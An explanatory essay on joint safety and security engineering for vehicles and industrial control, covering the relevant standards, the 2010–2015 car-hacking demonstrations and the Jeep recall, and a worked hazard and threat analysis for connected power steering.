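# Joint safety and security engineering in cars and industrial control, and what carries over to frontier AI

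## Safety, security and the terms both fields use

Safety engineering protects people and their surroundings from harm that a system may cause, chiefly through faults and errors. Security engineering protects the system from deliberate attack. In a software-controlled machine, both can be concerned with the same accident. For example, a car may steer out of its lane and harm people on the road because a steering sensor has failed or because someone has sent the steering a forged message.

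In November 2018 Honda began recalling 54 cars because a magnet in the steering's torque sensor could come loose, and the power assistance might then push the wrong way when the driver turned the wheel as far as it would go, according to Justia's *HONDA CR-V 2018*. A forged message needs a way into the car, but little stops it once it is inside. The designers of the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units, aimed for very high reliability and did not have security in mind, according to *TOMSAC* (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024).

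In a car with electric power steering, a motor adds torque to the driver's own effort, as Becker explains in research for the US government. A sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and a controller sets the motor accordingly. The controller also receives messages over the car's internal network, which includes a cellular unit that connects the car to the outside world.

Engineers have long handled the two causes separately. *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, by Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, describes an industry in which safety and security have separate standards and processes, and often separate teams and supervising authorities. This separation was easier to defend when safety systems weren't connected to other systems. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) calls the "air gap" between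 a safety system and outside networks often a myth, because builders now use commercial hardware and standard protocols. In a chemical plant, according to Control Global's *Safety and security*, an attack on the ordinary control system should cause at most a shutdown if the separate safety system works, but an attack on the safety system can remove that protection and lead directly to a catastrophe. Planned joint work by safety and security engineers on one system is called co-engineering.

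### The four standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from four standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two for industry. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the two for cars, one of them jointly with SAE International, an association of engineers.

- IEC 61508 (1998, second edition 2010) is the general safety standard for electronics that perform safety functions, and its vocabulary part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).
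- IEC 62443 (in parts since 2009) covers the security of industrial automation and control systems.
- ISO 26262 (2011, second edition 2018) adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics of road vehicles, and its vocabulary part is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018).
- ISO/SAE 21434, in full ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in vehicle electronics from first concept to decommissioning.

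### Hazards, threats and goals

A hazard is a state or condition that can lead to harm. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes it as a situation in which most of the causes of an accident are already present, so that one or two more will cause it. Steering torque that the driver has not asked for is a hazard, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on the speed, the traffic and the driver's reactions. One part can cause several hazards. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a torque-sensor defect in Ford Escapes and Mercury Mariners of model years 2008 to 2011 that could cut off power steering assistance while the car was moving. Loss of assistance calls for different countermeasures from assistance in the wrong direction.

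Carmakers use "hazard" more narrowly. ISO 26262, as reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of the vehicle system under study. This definition fits a broken sensor well but a forged message less well, because the steering may carry out the false command with every part working as designed.

Security engineers start with assets, the things worth protecting, and ask how someone could compromise them. A threat scenario describes one way to do so and the damage that follows. In ISO/SAE 21434, the compromise affects a property of the asset, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the steering, the asset is the stream of commands to the motor, the property is integrity, and the threat scenario is that an attacker forges a command through the cellular unit. The damage need not be physical.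 Theft of a driver's location history is a security matter and hardly a safety one, so the two fields overlap without either containing the other.

Both fields define risk as a combination of two quantities, but they share only one, the size of the damage. IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". ISO/SAE replaces probability with attack feasibility, a rating of how easily someone could carry out the attack.

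Once engineers have identified the hazards, they write safety goals, which are top-level safety requirements such as "The steering shall not apply torque that the driver has not requested." They derive cybersecurity goals from threat scenarios in the same way. They can then assign each goal a level that determines how rigorously the developer must work. Safety goals get an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and cybersecurity goals get a cybersecurity assurance level (CAL).

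A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues sketch one for a device such as a medical infusion pump. They split the top claim, that the device in use delivers its service properly, into a claim about the present and a claim about the future, then break each down until evidence can support it. When they go through the same argument with attackers in mind, the developer also has to state which attackers the case assumes and what resources they have. The claim that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one the evaluators examined matters more, since someone might tamper with the device on the way. The claim about the future has to allow for attackers who become more capable over the device's lifetime. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a counterpart to the safety case, the cybersecurity case.

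### Why failure rates do not extend to attackers

Safety engineers can quantify some failures because hardware degrades. IEC 61508 calls a failure random when it occurs at a random time and results from hardware degradation. Engineers can estimate the rate of such failures by running many identical parts for many hours and counting how many fail. ISO defines the failure rate, λ, as the probability density of failure divided by the probability of survival, and assumes that it is constant. The probability that a part fails within t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

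For a safety function that a single system performs continuously, IEC lets developers claim a target no lower than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would together have about 0.4 dangerous failures a year.

Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they follow deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes them. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia describes the typical pattern, in which an error in the specification or design stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs or an environmental condition exposes it. Every car with the same software version has the same error, and a second computer running the same code offers no protection against it.

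Hardware has systematic faults too. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* lists a capacitor rated for too low a voltage alongside missing requirements and software-induced failures. Honda's loose magnet also seems to be a systematic fault, since the fix for a badly secured part is a better way of securing it. The boundary between systematic and random failures is not perfectly clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) finds the definition of random failure incomplete and gives the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. These flips happen at random times, but they can occur without any component having degraded.

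IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets developers claim that a safety function has reached its numerical target if they have met all the requirements of the standard. This convention substitutes a rigorous process for the missing probability estimate.

An attacker can make a system fail more often than its safety analysis assumes. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* considers a system with a flaw that leads to harm whenever the system enters a certain bad state. In ordinary use, the system enters that state with some frequency, even if nobody knows what that frequency is. An attacker who understands the flaw can cause the state on purpose. The chapter's example is a programmable device that cuts off the current in a large building when it detects a leak. Experience suggests that the device malfunctions once a year,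 and the safety analysis relies on that figure. An intruder then gets in through the smart meter and reprograms the device to malfunction. The operator resets it, but the intruder does the same thing the next day, so the device now malfunctions daily even though its hardware is no less reliable than before.

Amorim, Schneider and colleagues conclude that nobody can meaningfully measure the likelihood of an attack, partly because an attacker's motives change over time. They add that wide use of a mass-produced component helps safety, because its flaws and failure probabilities become known, but can hurt security, because attackers can exploit a published weakness wherever the component is installed.

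Some techniques surveyed in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), however, do combine probabilities for failures and attack steps to calculate the probability of an accident. The arithmetic is sound, but the figures for attack steps have to come largely from judgement. A count of past attacks cannot confirm them in the way that field returns confirm a failure rate, because an attacker who meets a good defence tries something else. Such figures may still help to rank attacks, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a car meets a target for failures per hour.

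*The Notion of Security Risk* therefore proposes rating the barriers that remain between an attacker and the harm on a five-level scale. At the first level, nobody knows of the vulnerability. At the second, someone knows of it but has no exploit, i.e. no working means of triggering it. At the third, an exploit exists, and at the fourth, there is also a way to get it into the system. At the fifth, the exploit is inside the system and ready to run. Engineers combine the level with the severity of the hazard, without guessing whether anyone will attack. Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434 similarly rates the ease of an attack without considering the attacker's intentions.

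### Two linked analyses or one

If safety and security measure risk differently, one analysis may not serve both. Co-engineering methods either link separate safety and security analyses (integrated methods) or merge them into one (unified methods). Of the 68 methods in a 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues, as summarised by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 37 are integrated and 31 are unified. Only 20 of the 68 draw on the relevant standards.

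The case against merging goes back to Eames and Moffett's *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (1999). They worked through the requirements of an air traffic control system to find what goes wrong when people try to harmonise the two fields. Safety and security analysts used different models of the same system and documented their results in different structures. Their requirements interacted, but each field produced its own in isolation. Eames and Moffett concluded that in most situations it is "inappropriate to attempt to unify safety and security risk analysis techniques" (quoted by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues). They saw value in integration that harmonises techniques from each field, which lets specialists keep the methods they know.

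The two fields calculate probabilities differently, which gives this some support. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident down into the failures that could cause it, and an attack tree does the same for the steps of an attack. Suppose that either of two independent events, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, would be enough to cause the outcome. A fault tree gives 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. An attack tree, as Kolb and colleagues explain, takes the larger value, 0.2, which makes sense if the attacker picks the most promising route. A merged tree has to either apply one rule to both kinds of event or keep track of which is which, and in the second case the merger is only partial.

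Those who favour merging safety and security focus on the harm rather than its cause. Kolb and colleagues note that one may ask whether it matters if a failure or an attack caused a disruption, and that a tree which ignores the difference lets engineers keep using all their existing tools. Bloomfield and colleagues call for a unified method of assessing threats to safety and security. Safety engineers rely on several independent barriers so that one failure does not defeat them all, but Bloomfield and colleagues worry that an attacker may be able to defeat barriers that would never fail together by chance, a threat that a safety team working alone could easily miss.

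Fully merging the two fields hides the relations between them. Safety and security measures can depend on, reinforce or contradict each other, or be independent. For example, a locked door keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues observe that a tree that treats failures and attacks alike cannot be used to study such a trade-off. None of the 14 techniques they compared had introduced a new way to represent these relations, and they found no large case studies, so the choice between integrated and unified methods is based more on argument than on trials.

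Which approach is practical seems to depend largely on who does the work. Apvrille and Li's toolkit handles safety, security and performance together, but according to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, it assumes that a single person or team is responsible for the initial design. That may hold for a small device. A carmaker has separate departments and many suppliers, so Eames and Moffett's advice looks more practical there. The two automotive standards are also closer to that advice, since each keeps its own risk analysis and requires companies to set up communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity.

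## How remote car hacks led to SAE J3061

Carmakers had no shared procedure for connecting security work to safety work until January 2016, when SAE International issued J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook modelled on ISO 26262. An SAE committee had almost finished the draft about six months before two researchers took control of a Jeep remotely in July 2015, so that hack can't have prompted the guidebook. The Jeep hack was the last in a series of demonstrations that began in 2010, each of which undermined an assumption that safety engineers had made.

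### Demonstrations from 2010 to 2014

In May 2010, Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published *Experimental security analysis of a modern automobile*. Once connected to a car's internal network, they could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. The designers of such networks had allowed for parts failing but not for forged messages.

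Critics objected that anyone who can plug a computer into a car can also cut its brake lines. Many of the same researchers called this objection justified and set out to answer it in 2011. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues looked for ways to break into a mass-produced sedan's computers without touching the car. Mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the cellular connection each gave them control. They also compromised two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent both a single command, which for safety only made the audio systems chime. Failure rates describe parts that break at different times in different cars, so they don't account for an attacker who can use a cellular connection to make many cars fail together.

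The 2011 work also cast doubt on how carmakers bought software. Nearly all the flaws were at the boundaries between code written by different organisations. A carmaker would write a specification, and a supplier would deliver a finished unit that had passed its own tests, often without handing over the source code. The car could be insecure even if every unit met its specification, because one company's programmers had misunderstood what another's code required.

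The researchers told General Motors and the regulator privately and did not name the car. SC Magazine's *GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control of vehicle* later identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala. GM took about five years and several attempts to find a fix that worked, while millions of its vehicles remained vulnerable. UW CSE (2015), some of the researchers' own computer science department, blames a lack of preparation across the industry more than negligence at GM. Secrecy protected drivers in the meantime, but it probably also helped other carmakers treat remote attacks as hypothetical.

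Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive took the opposite approach. They spent about ten months hacking a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape over a wired connection, and released their source code and data with IOActive's *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (2013). According to Dark Reading's *Car Hackers Release Tools*, they made the Prius brake at 80 miles per hour and jerked its steering wheel out of the driver's control. They also disabled the Escape's brakes at low speed.

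Steering was the one major system that the earlier team had not controlled in the Impala. Safety engineers count a driver's ability to recover from a fault in a design's favor, and a driver can correct many small steering errors. That ability helps much less if an attacker chooses the speed and the moment. Ford replied that the attack was a "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle", and Toyota said that it focused on remote attacks. Both companies were repeating the 2010 objection about physical access, which Checkoway and colleagues had answered two years earlier.

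Miller and Valasek turned to remote attacks in *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2014), an IOActive report that compared many car models by their remote entry points, internal network layout and computer-controlled driving functions. Valasek's *Remote survey paper (car hacking)* (2014) notes that they worked from carmakers' documentation for mechanics and did not physically examine the cars. The comparison challenged the habit of treating only some units as safety-related, because a radio that can send messages to the brakes matters to safety too.

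Dark Reading's *The World's Most Hackable Cars* (2014) lists the 2014 Jeep Cherokee among the cars that Miller and Valasek thought most likely to be hacked, and the Dodge Viper among the least likely. Miller and Valasek also warned that a car that looked secure on paper might be trivial to exploit. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled both models because both could have the same vulnerable radio.

### The Jeep Cherokee and its recall

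In July 2015, Miller and Valasek broke into a moving Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected entertainment unit. They cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. They could also turn the steering wheel. Miller explained their reasoning to Scientific American (*Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*): "We figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely." In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) recalls that they could have compromised any one of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room, as long as the vehicle was switched on.

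A gateway chip in the Jeep stood between the entertainment unit and the network that carried driving commands, but it accepted new software without verifying it, and Miller and Valasek reprogrammed it. An engineer who counts such a gateway as protection assumes that it will keep running its factory software, which is reasonable unless someone has a motive to change it. The researchers attacked the car hundreds of times during their work, and it never contacted Chrysler to report a problem.

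Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, had known about the flaw for a year and a half. The chronology it gave the regulator, NHTSA, begins in January 2014, when an outside firm's penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) found a communications port left open by mistake (FCA US, 2015). The company put a fix into new cars from July 2014 but did not release one for 2013 and 2014 models until July 2015. It first planned to offer that update under an extended warranty. On 21 July, the day *Wired* published its account of the hack, NHTSA asked for a safety recall.

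FCA US agreed to the recall, but an internal committee decided on 23 July that the vulnerability was not a "defect" in the legal sense. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) the next day included the sentence "No defect has been found." The company also stressed that the hack had required prolonged physical access to a vehicle. Miller and Valasek did need a car to study, but they could then use what they learned to hack others remotely.

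The dispute over the word "defect" had some basis, because regulators usually find defects through reports of things going wrong. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the form that opened its inquiry into the recall, lists no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths, only the researchers' demonstration under "Other". The inquiry later found 30 complaints from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them filed after the *Wired* article. Investigators confirmed none of them, according to the closing summary reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*. NHTSA therefore obtained a recall because of what an attacker could do, with no accident on record. In March 2016 it was still writing guidance on when a vulnerability counts as a safety defect, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016).

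The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, and FCA US later added 7,810 Jeep Renegades in a separate one. The cellular provider blocked the long-range route within days, without any action by owners. The software update took longer, but the company had remedied about 98.6% of the vehicles by July 2017, based on figures in FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). UCSD CSE's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* (2015) cites an Associated Press report that Fiat Chrysler was the first carmaker to recall cars over a cybersecurity problem. According to Sherman and Palluch's *Cybersecurity Considerations for Vehicles* (2015), the $105 million penalty that the company incurred in the same month as the recall concerned 23 earlier recalls, although some accounts link it with this one.

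### The committee was already at work

A July 2012 law had required NHTSA to examine whether vehicle electronics needed new safety standards, including protection against unauthorised access, and to seek public comment. NHTSA opened its request for comments in 2014, asking whether security could fit into a modified safety process or needed its own. SAE replied that J3061 was "nearing completion" and should appear in 2015. Mobility Engineering's *SAE Committee Busy Developing Standards to Confront the Cybersecurity Threat* reported this reply around the turn of the year, about six months before the Jeep went into the ditch.

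By then SAE had already described the draft's main features, which were a security process built on the framework of ISO 26262 and the same two ways of organising the work that appear in the published guidebook. The Jeep hack therefore can't explain these choices. The demonstrations of 2010 and 2011 are a more plausible cause, since NHTSA began its research on vehicle cybersecurity in 2011, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they prompted SAE to act. The Jeep hack more likely affected how carmakers received the guidebook, because it showed a large audience that attackers didn't need physical access to the car, as skeptics had objected.

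When a reader of Tech Briefs asked whether J3061 would have prevented the recent car hacks, Barbara Czerny of the supplier ZF TRW, who helped write the guidebook, answered that it would not. She argued that a structured process makes a successful attack less likely and directs effort to the largest risks, whereas ad hoc measures can add cost and still miss the worst vulnerabilities.

### What J3061 asks for

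SAE International published J3061, the *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems*, in 2016 as a recommended practice, so companies may adapt it. It sets out a lifecycle that runs from the concept phase through production, operation and service to decommissioning. Its appendices describe techniques for analysing threats, good practice in laying out a car's electronics, and tools for testing security.

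J3061 borrows from ISO 26262 most clearly at the start of the lifecycle. Under ISO 26262, engineers do a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) while the product is still a concept. J3061 puts a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) at the same stage. The team identifies possible threats, rates them, and decides which ones the design must counter and how strongly. David Ward of the engineering firm Horiba MIRA explained in Mobility Engineering's *SAE Security Guideline Set to Provide Structure for Connected Vehicles* that the rating depends on how much skill attackers need and how easily they can get the necessary knowledge. For power steering, the HARA would cover unrequested torque, and the TARA would cover a forged command.

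There is a practical reason to consider attackers early. Carmakers and suppliers told GAO that they cannot add protections such as message authentication to existing vehicles, and that designing and producing a new vehicle takes about five years. A team that first considers attackers when it tests a finished car can close a port, but may have to keep the network behind it. Fiat Chrysler's penetration test came about a year and a half after the affected radios went into production.

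J3061 also has to cover events that a safety process can largely ignore. Lisa Boran of Ford, who also helped write it, said companies need a plan for responding to incidents and should consider what happens when a car changes owners. The speakers at the same event doubted that certification would help, since it encourages people to tick boxes while attackers change their methods. Ward added that a company without a working quality process shouldn't expect reliable results from adding a security process.

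### One process or two

SAE answered NHTSA's question by letting each company choose. Safety and security engineers can follow one combined process, or they can run parallel processes with "communication points", fixed moments in development when the two teams compare and align their results. SAE calls the combined process "integrated", but the choice is about how to organise people and schedules, so a combined process can still contain a separate HARA and TARA.

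In a combined process, safety and security engineers discover disagreements early. Suppose safety engineers want the steering controller to switch off power assistance whenever incoming messages look implausible. A security engineer would notice that an attacker could then disable the assistance by sending implausible messages. Working together, they can settle this before other requirements depend on the shutdown, whereas teams working in parallel may not notice the problem until their next synchronisation point, by which time they already do. Joint work also suits hazards with mixed causes, such as Ward's example of unintended acceleration, which may involve several systems and may originate in a security breach.

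In its comments to NHTSA, SAE gave many of the reasons for running safety and security as parallel processes. Security work also covers privacy, extortion and car theft. Testing differs too, because a durability tester knows which events can cause trouble and can design a test for each, while a penetration tester has to look for attack routes that nobody has listed. New attacks also keep appearing after release, so security engineers may have to reopen their analysis even when nothing has changed for the safety engineers. Many carmakers already had a working ISO 26262 process in 2016, and the speakers at the J3061 event warned that a security programme must not make existing processes less effective.

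Parallel safety and security processes seem the safer choice for a large carmaker, since they leave a proven safety process intact. However, their value depends on the synchronisation points, where the two teams compare results. If the teams first do this when the design is finished, they gain little over never meeting at all.

### From guidebook to standard

J3061 soon gained some official standing. In October 2016 NHTSA published proposed guidance on vehicle cybersecurity, and its *U.S. DOT issues Federal guidance to the automotive industry* lists J3061 among the efforts the guidance followed.

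SAE had intended the guidebook as a foundation for later standards. Shortly after its release, SAE and ISO formed a joint task force to write its replacement, ISO/SAE 21434, which was published in August 2021. The new standard kept the emphasis on an early TARA but turned much of the advice into requirements. In *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) identified 12 changes needed to make HEAVENS, a threat analysis method that J3061 had suggested and several companies used, comply with the new standard.

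SAE International's *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* is dated 15 December 2021 and has the status "stabilized", which SAE gives to documents it keeps available but no longer routinely revises.

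## Running hazard and threat analysis together

Carmakers that follow both ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 run a hazard analysis (HARA) and a threat analysis (TARA) on the same system. The joint work has seven steps: define the system, run the HARA, run the TARA, exchange results, set goals, derive requirements, and test. The example below applies these steps to the connected power steering, using illustrative ratings that do not come from any carmaker.

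### Defining the system

Both standards call the system under study the "item", meaning one or more components that together perform a vehicle function. The steering item includes the torque sensor, the controller, the motor and the messages the controller receives. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists what a TARA needs from the item definition: the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture, and assumptions such as whether the car encrypts its messages.

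Safety and security engineers may draw the system boundary differently. The cellular unit isn't part of the steering, so a safety engineer may leave it out and treat its messages as inputs that sometimes arrive late or garbled. A security engineer needs to include the whole route from the cellular unit to the controller, because the attack comes that way. If each team writes its own definition of the system, they can find themselves comparing results for two different systems. Sharing one definition avoids this and takes little extra work.

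### The hazard analysis

In a HARA, engineers ask how each function could go wrong, often using guidewords. *SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) uses eight: no, unintended, too early, too late, less, more, inverted and intermittent. For power steering, "no" covers the loss of assistance in the Ford Escapes, "inverted" covers Honda's loose magnet, and "unintended" covers a car that steers itself.

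The engineers then place each malfunction in a driving situation and rate the combination in three ways. For self-steering at motorway speed, the ratings could be:

- Severity S3, the highest, because a car that leaves its lane at that speed can kill people.
- Exposure E4, the highest, because drivers spend a large share of their time at such speeds.
- Controllability C3, the highest, because few drivers could overpower the motor before the car leaves its lane.

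Only a rating of S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability gives ASIL D, the most demanding safety level. Wolschke and colleagues rated a missing roadworks warning S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C because exposure is one step lower.

Exposure describes how often the car is in the situation, not how often the steering fails. In a HARA, engineers assume that the malfunction happens and judge how bad it would be, so they can complete the analysis before they know any failure rates.

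### The threat analysis

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps of a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434, in order. The team first identifies assets and the damage that compromising them could cause, then the threat scenarios, then the impact of the damage. Next it works out attack paths, rates how feasible each one is, derives a risk value and decides how to respond.

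In the steering example, the threat scenario is the forged command from the cellular unit, and the damage scenario is that the car turns out of its lane at motorway speed. The team rates the impact on road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each from negligible to severe. It has to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, so S3 in the HARA becomes "severe" in the TARA.

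The attack path has three stages. The attacker breaks into the cellular unit over the internet, gets past any gateway to the network that carries driving commands, and sends the controller a message that it accepts as genuine. To rate the path, the team can add up points for the effort it takes, using an example scale in an annex to the standard:

| Factor | Assumed level | Points | Range of the scale |
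|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months | 17 | 0–19 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | 0–8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted | 3 | 0–11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0–10 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 0–9 |
| **Total** | | **30** | |

"Restricted" knowledge could be a specification that a carmaker shares only with its suppliers. The window of opportunity is unlimited because the attacker can try the cellular connection repeatedly without going near the car.

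More points mean more effort and so a less feasible attack. A total of 0 to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low, so the forged steering command, with 30 points, has very low feasibility. The standard's example risk matrix uses a scale from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, it gives a risk value of 2 when feasibility is very low, 3 when it is low, 4 when it is medium and 5 when it is high, so the forged steering command gets a 2. Unger and colleagues reproduce the points, thresholds and matrix, and Breier and Hou (2026) give the same points and thresholds in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

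Finally, the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. A company could retain a risk of 2, provided it records its reasons.

### How much the risk value depends on assumptions

The same accident now has the highest possible safety level and nearly the lowest possible risk value. The two results are consistent because the HARA assumes the malfunction happens, while the TARA discounts the harm by the effort needed to cause it. But the risk value is much less stable than the safety level.

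Elapsed time accounts for 17 of the 30 points. If the team thinks an expert would need one month instead of six, that factor falls to 4 points. The total is then 17, which makes the feasibility medium and the risk value 4. The example scale has no step between one month and six, so a modest disagreement about how long an attack takes can double the risk value.

Breier and Hou point out that the required time and expertise also depend on what attackers already know. The first attacker may need months to find a method, but someone who copies a published attack needs only the procedure and the equipment. If someone copying the steering attack needs a week and no restricted information, and the other factors are unchanged, the total is 1 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

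The choice of rating method can have as large an effect. Besides the points scale, ISO/SAE 21434 gives two example methods. One is based only on where the attacker is and rates every attack over a network as highly feasible, so the steering attack gets a risk value of 5. The other uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that multiplies weights for the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges required and the need for a user's help. For a complex network attack that needs neither privileges nor help, the result is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.2, well above the limit of 1.05 for very low feasibility, so the risk value is at least 3.

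Both alternatives err in the other direction when an attacker needs physical access. Breier and Hou show that these methods rate the feasibility of every such attack as very low, whether an open debug port exposes a key shared by a whole fleet or the key sits in a well-tested secure chip. A team can distinguish these cases with the points scale, but only if its assumptions about time and equipment are right. Breier and Hou also cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that the scale gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

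For attacks on hardware, Breier and Hou recommend rating how hard the attack is for a follower, who reuses the first attacker's method, unless evidence shows that each new attacker would have to repeat the hard part. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so a method has plenty of time to spread. The argument seems at least as strong for remote attacks, since a follower doesn't even need physical access to the car. For a hazard rated S3, a risk value of 2 that assumes a first attacker is a weak reason to do nothing. The team would have to re-rate the attack anyway if someone published a method after release.

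When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the most feasible one to rate the risk. A team that studies a sophisticated path but overlooks a simpler one will therefore rate the risk too low. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

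### Exchanging results

The safety team gives its hazards to the security team, which uses them as damage scenarios in the TARA. In the steering example, the security team receives "self-steering at motorway speed, S3", so it doesn't have to describe the accident itself or guess how serious it would be. The security team then gives its threats to the safety team, which adds them as causes of hazards it already knows about. The list of causes for self-steering now includes "forged command through the cellular unit" as well as "torque sensor fails" and "software error".

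Wolschke and colleagues describe a cross-check of this kind, based on a draft of ISO/SAE 21434. After a first pass through the TARA, the security experts collect the damage scenarios they think affect safety. They and the safety experts then compare each one with the hazardous events in the HARA. If a damage scenario matches a hazardous event, the team can use the safety engineers' catalogues of driving situations to refine the scenario. A scenario with no match may concern only security, like the theft of location data.

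A missing counterpart can also mean the HARA is incomplete. Martin, Bramberger and colleagues give an example in *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*. An owner leases the battery of an electric car and so doesn't care how long it lasts. The owner alters the software to charge the battery faster than is safe, and it could catch fire. A safety analysis that considers only faults would miss this. A separate security analysis would focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and might not connect the altered software to a fire.

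The safety team should also recheck its exposure ratings when the security team reports a threat. A fatal and uncontrollable malfunction gets only ASIL A if the driving situation is rare enough for E1. This makes sense for a fault, which is unlikely to coincide with the rare situation, but an attacker can wait for that situation. The ASIL may stay the same, since ISO 26262 defines it for malfunctions, but the security team still needs to know that it is low only because the situation is rare.

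### Setting goals and deriving requirements

The HARA produces the safety goal of preventing unrequested torque, now rated ASIL D. The TARA produces a cybersecurity goal, which may get its own cybersecurity assurance level (CAL). The two are easier to keep consistent if the cybersecurity goal refers to the safety goal, for example "Protect the integrity of steering commands so that the steering does not apply unrequested torque."

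*In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle* (Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie, 2018) includes a pair of goals written this way. They are for a positioning component in a highway autopilot that must switch on only where the road is certified for it. The HARA gave S3, E4, C3 and ASIL D, because nobody could predict what the autopilot would do on other roads. The cybersecurity goal required integrity protection to fulfil the safety goal, which it quoted word for word. Anyone who later weakens the integrity protection can therefore see from the goal that safety depends on it. The TARA also listed the safety manager as the owner of the asset.

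Both teams then turn their goals into requirements. For the steering, safety engineers might require a second torque sensor and a cap on the motor's torque. Security engineers might require the controller to authenticate each command and the gateway to block steering messages from the cellular unit. The torque cap also limits what a forged command can do, as long as the attacker can't change the cap. Other requirements conflict, and methods such as TOMSAC are meant to resolve those conflicts.

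Evidence that satisfies one team doesn't automatically satisfy the other. Some safety processors run the same program on two cores and compare the results, which catches random errors. Breier and Hou cite work in which researchers successfully attacked ASIL D-certified processors of this kind by deliberately inducing faults in them.

The 2018 study found little overlap between safety and security in the design phases. Working on both together saved no labour in the analysis or the requirements, and encryption was the only countermeasure that served both. The benefit was a smaller risk of missing a dependency that would later force a redesign. Testing offered larger savings, because the two teams could share test environments and most of the required tests check general quality. These findings come mainly from modelling the process for one component, so they are better evidence of where savings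 are possible than of how large they are.

### Deriving attack tests from safety goals

SaSeVAL, the method by Wolschke and colleagues, connects the HARA to security testing. The testers first build a library of threats to the car's assets. They sort these threats into the six types in Microsoft's STRIDE scheme: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They list possible attacks under each type, then look for attacks of each type that could violate each safety goal from the HARA.

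For every such attack, they describe the starting situation, the expected defences, and what would count as success or failure. A description for the steering might start with the car at motorway speed and a forged command arriving through the cellular unit. The attack succeeds if the motor applies torque and fails if the controller rejects the command. The safety goal also sets a deadline, since ISO 26262 assigns it a time within which the system must react to a fault. Finally, the testers check that each threat in the library appears in at least one description. If a threat doesn't, they either write a description for it or record why it doesn't apply.

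Wolschke and colleagues tried this on two cases. In the first, a roadside unit warns a self-driving car about roadworks so that the car can return control to the driver. A HARA with 29 ratings produced six safety goals, which led to 23 attack descriptions. In one, an attacker floods the car with messages until the warning service shuts down. In another, an attacker replays genuine warnings from a different location, which encryption and authentication alone don't prevent. The second case is a system that opens a car by smartphone. It had four safety goals, and the analysis found 27 attacks that could affect safety and two that concerned only privacy.

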